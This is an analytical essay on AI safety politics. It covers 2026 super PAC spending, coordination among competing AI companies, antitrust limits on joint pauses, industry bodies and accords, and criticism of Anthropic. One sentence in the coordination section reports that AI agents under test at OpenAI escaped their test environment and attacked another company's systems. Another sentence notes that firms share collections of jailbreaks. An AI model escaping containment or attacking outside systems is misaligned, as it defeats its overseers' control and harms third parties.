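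Leicht concluded that a fund can undo the work of another twice its size. If safety money comes from a few recognisable sources, opponents know whom to attack, and each side has a reason to fight wherever the other does. He also thought the fight had scared other politicians away from AI, and wrote that leaders in Congress were encouraging members to take no position on it.

Public First can reply that it was also trying to stop Leading the Future from acquiring a reputation like Fairshake's, and the evidence supports this. After the primary, OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, about three times what Leading the Future had spent against Bores. In October, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, distanced himself from it. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The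 attack on Bores became a warning to the industry's donors at least as much as to politicians, though the employees might have protested just as much if nobody had defended him.

### Wins and losses in November

When NDTV Profit counted, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. The industry's network had mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective. In March, for example, American Mission spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober, a Trump-endorsed Texan who won his primary easily. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that all three Texans whom Public First supported had to compete in run-offs.

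Fairshake made its record look better in the same way. It claimed 86 wins in 93 races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

Leading the Future entered three competitive general elections and lost all of them, by Gage's count. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

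This was a very good election for Democrats, who gained more than 40 seats in the House. A candidate's party therefore predicted the results better than the source of the AI money did. The table counts the general-election candidates whom Gage names for each group, which leaves out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First supported them | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |
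| Leading the Future supported them | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together opposed them | 0 of 1 won | 0 of 9 won |

In Florida's 25th district, Jared Moskowitz beat Scott Singer. Leading the Future had helped Moskowitz, a Democrat, in the primary, and Public First supported Singer, a Republican. The result would be surprising if voters had chosen mainly by who was tougher on AI companies.

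Safety groups like to quote the last row of the table. Guardrails Alliance had five targets in the general election and Tomorrow Together had six, and all 11 lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* pointed out. Campaigners also tend to choose opponents who look beatable.

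If each of the nine Republicans already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 39% of the time without these groups' involvement. With an 80% chance each, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. But the same national mood affects every race in a wave election, so the real chance of all nine losing would be higher. To find out whether the groups made a difference, a researcher would have to compare their targets with Republicans in similar seats whom the groups did not target.

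A Democratic wave can't explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, because he was a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. His defeat is the best evidence that the group can influence a race, but it is only one race, and Gonzalez-Torres may have had other advantages.

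The November results are a weak test of the influence of AI money because so little of it went to close races. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone into contested general elections.

### Did size or variety help?

The elections weakened the case for a single fund that lawmakers fear, because an organisation that relies on one reputation can lose much of its influence in one night. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. White argued that much of the crypto industry's power in Congress had come from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, which are now much less frightening.

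Leading the Future did not reliably win agreement from the candidates it supported either. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Threats are also more useful to the industry than to its critics. The industry can prevent regulation by making a few key members of Congress nervous, but it is hard to frighten 60 senators into agreeing on the text of a new law. Safety groups can use threats in the same way as the industry when they want to block preemption.

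The evidence better supports Leicht's preference for variety, though not in every respect. Guardrails Alliance raised money from teachers and professors, which fits his prediction that groups with a distinct political identity would find new funders. The safety groups also avoided fighting one another. None of the Republicans whom Gage lists as Public First's candidates were among the ten targets. Curi reports that some Democrats complained to Guardrails Alliance that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans, but there is no sign that they blamed Public First.

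But outsiders still put the safety groups in one category, even after a few new groups appeared in one election year. Transformer's campaign finance tracker divides AI super PACs into two camps, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", and Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic together with safety advocates who have ties to effective altruism.

The variety within the two large networks can also be superficial. Both have a separate arm for each party that speaks to that party's voters. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, quoted Trump's praise of her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Leicht had warned that safety groups could not just pretend to be different. A Republican group that was different in his sense would have its own leaders and donors, and would sometimes oppose what Public First wants.

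Such a group would be useful now because a safety law will need some Republican votes in the next Senate, and Tomorrow Together is badly placed to win them. Public First's Republican arm had less than $315,000 left at the end of June, and most of its candidates lost in November. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the exception on Gage's list, but Fairshake had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so he has at least as much reason to be grateful to the crypto industry as to Public First.

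## Why is coordination harder when members are commercial competitors?

AI companies often profit from each other's losses, so their willingness to work together depends a great deal on how much a measure would cost each of them. The unions and parents' groups in an ordinary coalition may want different things, but they rarely profit when another member loses. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections, yet the two companies have tested each other's models, signed the same White House accord and issued a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography.

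### Rules that hurt a rival more

In a 2020 study of climate policy, the political scientist Amanda Kennard argued that a firm may support a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs by more. The same could happen with AI. Suppose companies A and B sell competing models, and a legislature is considering a strict testing rule. A already does most of the tests, so complying would cost it 2, compared with 8 for B. B would also have to delay some products and would lose customers to A, adding 4 to A's profit.

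| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | −2 | −8 |
| Profit that moves from B to A | +4 | −4 |
| Total | +2 | −12 |

A has a reason to lobby for this rule even if A doesn't care about safety, and B has a reason to oppose it even if B fears its own models. So a legislator can't learn much about the rule's merits from either company's position. The rule is worth having if it prevents 30 in harm to the public, even though the two companies together lose 10.

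Now suppose A and B belong to a body that acts only when both agree. B will refuse the strict rule. The US Climate Action Partnership won over some companies with free pollution permits, but A can't buy B's consent, because A gains only 2 from the rule and B would want at least 12 to accept it.

The joint body can still agree on a milder rule. Suppose any safety measure covering both companies is worth an extra 3 to each, because an accident at either would frighten the customers of both. A mild rule that costs each company 1 and causes no customers to switch would leave each 2 better off, so both would vote for it. The strict rule would leave A 5 better off and B 9 worse off, so A will support the mild rule in the joint body and campaign for the strict one in the legislature, where B has no vote.

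This is why a body of competitors tends towards the position of the member with the most to lose. It can ask for stricter rules only if they would burden members about equally, or if members fear an accident enough to accept an unequal burden.

The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who believe in a rule and people who profit from it. The phrase refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked them because legal sellers had to close for the day.

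A safety group that works with company A is in the Baptists' position. It may get a good law out of the alliance, but it should check the details. Suppose a second rule would protect the public just as well as the strict one and cost each company 3. The total cost would be 6 instead of 10, but A would lose 3 instead of gaining 2. If A's lawyers write the first draft, they have a reason to choose the more expensive rule.

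Critics often accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. When its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted more such accusations. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* objected particularly to limits on open models, which anyone can download. A company can't recall an open model once people have copied it, so a test that models must pass before release burdens a company that publishes its models more than one that, like Anthropic, keeps them on its own servers.

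That difference in cost doesn't show bad faith, because a model that nobody can recall is also harder to make safe after release. A fairer test is whether a company supports rules that burden itself and spare its smaller competitors. Anthropic supported SB 53, whose strictest duties apply only to very large developers. This counts against the idea that Anthropic only wants to keep start-ups out, though it doesn't rule out that the company also hoped to inconvenience large rivals with weaker safety practices.

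### Secrets

Some measures would benefit every company, but only if all of them took part. Suppose that waiting six months for more safety tests is worth 3 to each company. A company that waits also loses 5 if its rival carries on, because customers leave, but only 1 if both wait. Overall, a company that waits alone is 2 worse off, while two companies that wait together are each 2 better off. Each could do better still by carrying on in secret while the other waited.

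So the companies would have to check on each other, which would require access to unreleased models and training records, the things a competitor would most like to have. A weaker form of this problem affected the safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's systems in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that they tested only already public models. This protected both companies' secrets but meant that neither could warn the other about a danger before release.

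An outside evaluator can avoid part of the problem by inspecting both companies and telling each only whether the other has passed. In September 2026 Amodei proposed giving evaluators such as METR continuous access to AI companies' systems, much like the access employees have. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that bank supervisors already work this way and that a company can invite evaluators in without coordinating with anyone. Anthropic promised to do so whether or not its rivals did.

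### What competitors may legally do together

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The main US provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which courts interpret as banning agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The section does not apply to a company that pauses its own work without any understanding with its rivals, because the company has made no agreement.

Competitors are also allowed to lobby together. In the *Noerr* case (1961), railway companies paid for a publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt the trucking industry. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not stop competitors from jointly asking for a law, even if their aim is to damage someone else's business. *Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying officials. In that case, a small mining company claimed that large coal producers and the miners' union had persuaded the labour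 secretary to set a minimum wage that small mines could not afford.

*Pennington* is close to the invented example, with the large mines in the place of A. Under the ruling, AI companies can legally lobby, alone or together, for a rule because it hurts a rival. They could also campaign together for a law that would slow all of them down. The main exception is for sham petitions, which someone files to harass a competitor without wanting the government to act.

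Companies have less protection when they set standards among themselves. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a private fire-safety association whose electrical code many states copied into law. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, wanted to stop the association from approving plastic conduit, so they filled its annual meeting with people recruited to vote no. They won by four votes. They argued that this was a kind of lobbying, since states would adopt the result. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the vote took place in a private body whose members had money at stake. Many private standards are still legal, but a court can examine how the companies reached them and whom the standards hurt.

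This matters for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are developing. OpenAI confirmed the project on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they now planned to go ahead without it and hoped to start by early 2027.

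FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Without that kind of supervision, a body run by the three companies would look more like the association in *Allied Tube*. The danger, as *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central points out, is that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors can release their models.

### Agreements to slow down

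Agreements to delay products carry the most legal risk. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the "rule of reason". But they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal "per se", without asking whether they did any good.

Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output, in which case even a very good safety reason would probably not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from a society of engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court said, in effect, that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous.

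The most detailed discussion of AI pauses comes from the lawyer Nicholas Felstead. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examined a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then also stop work on similar models until they have suitable precautions. Alaga and Schuett described four versions, and the legal risk differs greatly between them:

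| Version | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | High; a court could well treat it as illegal per se |
| Each company signs with the same auditor and pauses if any company's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help the companies' case |
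| A law requires the pause | None |

OpenAI's charter raises a similar question. The company promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AI that outperforms people at most work, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the rival would have to accept its help, and a court might see the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. The legal problem also extends beyond the United States. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield discussed the promise in 2021, in an earlier study of how cooperation between AI developers could conflict with European competition law.

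In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Coordination between competitors stopped being a theoretical question on September 12, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

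Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued the companies. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or secret meetings. It treats the essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance. It cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. It also cites Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who would wait longer for better models, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

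The plaintiffs must show there was an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. An OpenAI official's statement that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks is more useful to them. But that work apparently concerned the standards body, which could exist without any promise to slow down. Even if the companies win, their lawyers will have a reason to advise silence. Anyone who can claim to have lost money can bring such a suit, and a successful plaintiff gets three times their losses.

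### Changing the rules

Felstead thought courts would allow most forms of safety cooperation, such as joint testing and sharing accident reports, after weighing the benefits and harms. He worried more that uncertainty would deter companies from cooperating. He suggested several ways to reassure them, each based on a tool the US government already has.

Congress could extend a 1993 law on joint research, which guarantees that courts will weigh a research venture's benefits and limits any damages to the actual loss for companies that notify the government in advance. The law excludes agreements that restrict the sale or distribution of products, so Felstead would add an exception for pauses that are open, temporary and subject to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that let companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has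 drafted such a bill for the risks of advanced AI.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could publish guidelines without new legislation. Their guidelines from 2000 described some collaborations as normally safe, for example if the partners held no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI companies would probably have been too large to qualify, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central.

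A company can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan. Felstead suspected that no AI company had done this because the department might decline to answer, which would leave the company more exposed than before. A favourable answer doesn't bind the department later, and neither an answer nor guidelines would stop private lawsuits like the one from September 2026.

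In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said he was open to "creative solutions" but still had to stop unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By October the administration was accusing the companies of seeking an antitrust exemption to protect themselves from competitors, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported similar doubts among some members of Congress and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, went further and called the request a ruse.

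The accusation that the companies are trying to protect themselves from competition fits some of their plans better than others. A standards body could keep smaller competitors out if customers or governments came to expect its approval. A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would give everyone else time to catch up, but it would protect the leaders if the government then imposed the same limits on companies that had not yet reached them.

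The companies also don't need an antitrust waiver for most of what they say they want. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests, and Amodei's outside evaluators need no waiver. The waiver matters mainly for a private agreement to slow down. Felstead (2026) returned to that problem in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* after Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify. The companies could avoid the antitrust problem by jointly asking Congress to require the pause, which *Noerr* allows, but they would then have to agree on the text of a law and wait for Congress to pass it.

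### The Frontier Model Forum

The longest-running example of cooperation between these companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale, have a record of working on safety, and intend to contribute. Each of the six members has a seat on the board.

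The Frontier Model Forum is funded by its members' fees and "does not engage in lobbying", according to its *Our mission*. It has people who could lobby, since four of its six board members work on policy or global affairs for their companies. But its members were divided over SB 1047. If the Forum had been required to take a position on that bill, it would have said something very vague or lost a member. By staying out of legislation, it avoids the subject on which its members' interests differ most.

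The Frontier Model Forum's best-documented achievement is an agreement, signed by all its members in March 2025, to share information about flaws in models, attempts to steal or manipulate models, and newly discovered capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had the task of setting up such a system from its launch in July 2023, so the agreement took 20 months. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers spent part of that time deciding what it should cover.

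In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It also said that the system protected trade secrets and complied with antitrust law. The Forum planned to let other AI companies take part. These are the Forum's own claims, and it has published very little about how the system works, so outsiders can't tell whether members share their most worrying discoveries or only those that don't embarrass them.

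Competitors can easily cooperate on jailbreaks, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's, and describing the trick reveals little about a company's own technology. Much of the Forum's other work also avoids hard choices. Its 2024 paper on security, for example, described how companies already approached the subject. A 2025 paper on biological risks was more ambitious, because it tried to define when a model needs extra safeguards.

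The Forum is also small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 per member. Anthropic alone later gave more than 13 times that amount to Public First Action. The Forum's low revenue could be a sign of free riding, but it leaves out the time that members' staff contribute and a separate $12 million research fund from the founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund has awarded about $9 million in two rounds of grants, including a grant to test whether AI models can help people with dangerous work on viruses.

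### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signers as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. Only four of the Forum's six members signed, without Microsoft and Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were at the meeting.

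Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also promised to bring in an outside auditor and to put a board committee in charge of the process. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

A promise of outside audits looks substantial, since the sponsors of SB 53 had to drop them to get their bill passed. But the accord is much easier for a company to accept than a law, because the company pays no fine if the audit goes badly. The company also picks its own auditor, an arrangement Bullock objected to in the Illinois bill.

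The accord resembles the mild rule in the invented example. Setting up a team and a board committee costs each signer roughly the same and doesn't move customers from one company to another. Nvidia, which sells chips to the other signers, could join because nobody promised to buy fewer chips. The promises also carry little antitrust risk, since each company's promises are about its own conduct.

The government has since made the accord somewhat firmer. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had until December 31 to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later. The accord's text, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, also says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress tries to do so, the companies will have to discuss who licenses the auditors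 and what happens after a bad report, and they may agree on less than they did in September.

### The statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they told the US government first and are withholding their methods. It does not name the algorithms. Both companies also moved up their own switch to newer, safer standards, now planned for the first half of 2027.

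A research company that withholds a result gives up something, because a rival could publish first and take the credit. A joint statement reduces that worry, and this one was unusually easy to agree on. Only two companies were involved, and each had made its own discovery, so neither had to give the other a secret. Neither could have sold a method for breaking the internet's security, and both depend on that security.

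The government was also closely involved. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the companies to pause their research on cryptography. The companies' joint statement described limits on who could see the findings and new safeguards in their models, but it did not announce a pause. So even in this favourable case, the public agreement covered how to handle a discovery both companies had already made, and did not commit either to stop looking for more.

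### Why the same companies fight over laws

Competitors have agreed most readily where cooperation cost them little or cost them all about the same:

| Subject | What a company gives up | What the companies have done |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks and threats | Very little | The Forum's six members share information |
| Chinese companies copying their models | Very little | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work together |
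| Defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks | Very little | More than 100 companies signed a public warning |
| Tests of each other's public models | Possible embarrassment | OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in 2025 |
| Internal controls and audits | Some money | Six companies made a voluntary promise |
| Slower development | Possibly a great deal, and unequally | Leaders endorsed the idea in public |
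| Safety laws | Depends on the law, and often unequal | Companies have lobbied on opposite sides |

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes a warning about cyberattacks that is in effect a sign-on letter. The signers urged other organisations to improve their defences and had to give up almost nothing themselves.

Companies in the Forum have little reason to push for a proposal that another member dislikes, because that member can refuse it. A law can pass without every company's consent, and if a company loses a fight over one, its competitors may benefit for years. Both sides therefore have good reason to spend money on lobbyists and super PACs, even if they agree about most of the risks.

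Differences in cost are unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's leaders may sincerely disagree about whether strict rules would make AI safer or just slow down American companies, which would lead to much the same lobbying. Some members of the Forum also profit when another member does well. AI Central notes that Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and that Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic.

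Still, the companies' positions have changed roughly in line with their costs. Meta fought SB 1047 but welcomed the milder SB 53, and industry lobbyists then wanted New York to match California, since a second law with the same duties would cost the companies very little. A safety coalition that wants companies to support a new rule may therefore do better to get it passed in one state first, even if some companies object, than to look for a text they all like beforehand.

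## What happens when safety groups depend on an AI company?

Anthropic has closer ties to AI safety groups than any other frontier AI company. It supports some of the laws that regulate its own business, and it supplied half the money Public First Action raised for 2026. So some safety groups get money or political help from a company they want the law to regulate.

### What Anthropic offers

The main argument for accepting Anthropic's money is that opponents of regulation have plenty of their own. Colin McGlynn, an AI policy adviser at Demand Progress Action, told The New Republic that he would prefer no AI super PACs, but since the Supreme Court allows them, he was glad that some of the money was being spent in favour of regulation.

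Anthropic also knows things that outsiders can't easily find out. In a public reply to a critic in October 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had seen worrying results when it tested whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for weapons (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Legislators who have to define a reportable safety incident need this kind of information, and CAIP's troubles suggest that a lobbying group without technical staff will struggle to supply it.

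A developer's support also makes it harder for other companies to say that nobody could comply with a rule. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It has also opposed its own industry on preemption. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei called the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times while the Senate was considering it in 2025.

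*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that the strategy is deeply flawed, but concedes that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei calls this effect on competitors a "race to the top". It is plausible, but nobody can observe what the competitors would have done without Anthropic.

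### What the partnership costs

A donor can influence a group without giving it instructions, because the staff can guess which proposals would make the next grant less likely. This influence matters more when the donor may change its position. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, and in February 2026 it removed that promise. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that such one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

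Kaplan may be right that one company's pause would achieve little. But a safety group that had proposed a law modelled on Anthropic's promise would have had to choose in February between defending its proposal and keeping Anthropic as a partner.

The partnership also makes it easy to accuse safety groups of serving a company. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser on AI, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture". He means that Anthropic uses fear to get rules that only it can easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter defending open models, and Anthropic was the best-known company that didn't sign. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban on open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does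 not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A safety group that wants limits on open models may now look like Anthropic's agent, even if it held that view before Anthropic existed.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that AI experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, and that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, eight years before he helped found Anthropic. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products, but it doesn't show that the rules a company proposes are the best ones.

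Critics also make this accusation against groups that got their money from someone else. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a hostile commentary, points out that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and that a fund associated with him recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025. It admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

The commentary's main example suggests some independence. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were gambling with human lives. The commentary complains that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was among the first to spread this accusation. An organisation under Anthropic's control would be very unlikely to do that. A believer in the theory could answer that any alarm about AI helps Anthropic get regulation, but then both praise and criticism of the company would count as evidence of its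 control.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

The sharpest attack on Anthropic came from a safety group, the Center for AI Safety, which published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The three-sentence statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject the company's attempt to gain power.

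The organisers gave three main reasons, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026). The first was that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage. The company's filing for the share sale supports this, as it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its Claude model helps to build the next, Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reported. The second, which nobody disputes, was that in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The third was that it had lobbied to weaken safety bills.

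None of this shows whether Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals'. A reader could agree with the whole statement and still think OpenAI is worse. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) noted that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test.

More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI, and Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. But they also included a former prime minister of Nepal, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

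According to the signalling argument, that should make the statement more persuasive, but some of the signers have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Verdon runs an AI hardware company, and Igor Babuschkin, another signer, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs a new AI firm. The wording also lets people sign for opposite reasons. To an advocate of open models, "self-serving regulation" can mean rules too strict for small developers, while to Soares it can mean rules too weak to prevent a disaster. The signers are a very loose network, since they agreed on a complaint but probably could not have agreed on a law.

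Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The closest it has come to an answer is Amodei's October reply to his critic Nathan Calvin of Encode. Amodei admitted some mistakes, defended the changes to the safety policy as necessary for flexibility, and listed decisions that had cost the company money, such as refusing to sell to Chinese-owned firms. He also wrote that something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company as large as Anthropic. He was apparently less welcoming of criticism inside the company. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a New York Times article in which he urged employees to stop listening to outside activists.

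The statement did not prevent the share sale, which raised more than $81 billion.

### Did Anthropic try to weaken state bills?

The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. The center co-sponsored California's SB 1047, so it knew the negotiations over that bill at first hand, but it also had a reason to resent how they went.

The allegation is largely correct about SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only if the legislature amended it. The company wanted California to hold developers responsible mainly after a catastrophe, instead of enforcing standards beforehand, and it opposed a new state body to oversee frontier models. Senator Wiener then dropped that body and made other changes, partly on Anthropic's advice, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation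 Legislation* (2024). In August, Amodei wrote that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he wasn't certain.

These changes weakened the bill, whether or not they also improved it. Anthropic's own account is similar. In a post that The Code archived, a writer for the company described Anthropic as "ambivalent" about SB 1047. Samin, who runs a small AI governance organisation and later signed the statement, complained in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that Anthropic had mostly failed to support the bill. He also claimed that the company's lobbyists sound much like OpenAI's in private, but he offered no evidence beyond an invitation to ask the officials.

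Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly criticised the RAISE Act after New York's legislature passed it in 2025. He said some definitions were too broad and companies might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state penalised them. Industry lobbyists and California's example were also pushing the governor towards a weaker text, so it is unclear how much Clark's objections mattered.

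SB 53 is the best evidence on Anthropic's side. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic's public endorsement can't confirm this, because it came on September 8, 2025, three days after Wiener's amendments had weakened the bill. But Amodei is unlikely to have invented the claim, since he made it in a reply to Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 53 and who would probably have known if it was false.

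| Proposal | What Anthropic did | Does it support the allegation? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for amendments, then gave guarded support | Yes |
| Federal moratorium on state laws, 2025 | Opposed it in public | No |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Criticised its definitions and enforcement | Partly |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it; says it wanted a stronger bill | No |
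| Anthropic's own draft federal bill, 2026 | Proposed overriding some state laws | Partly |

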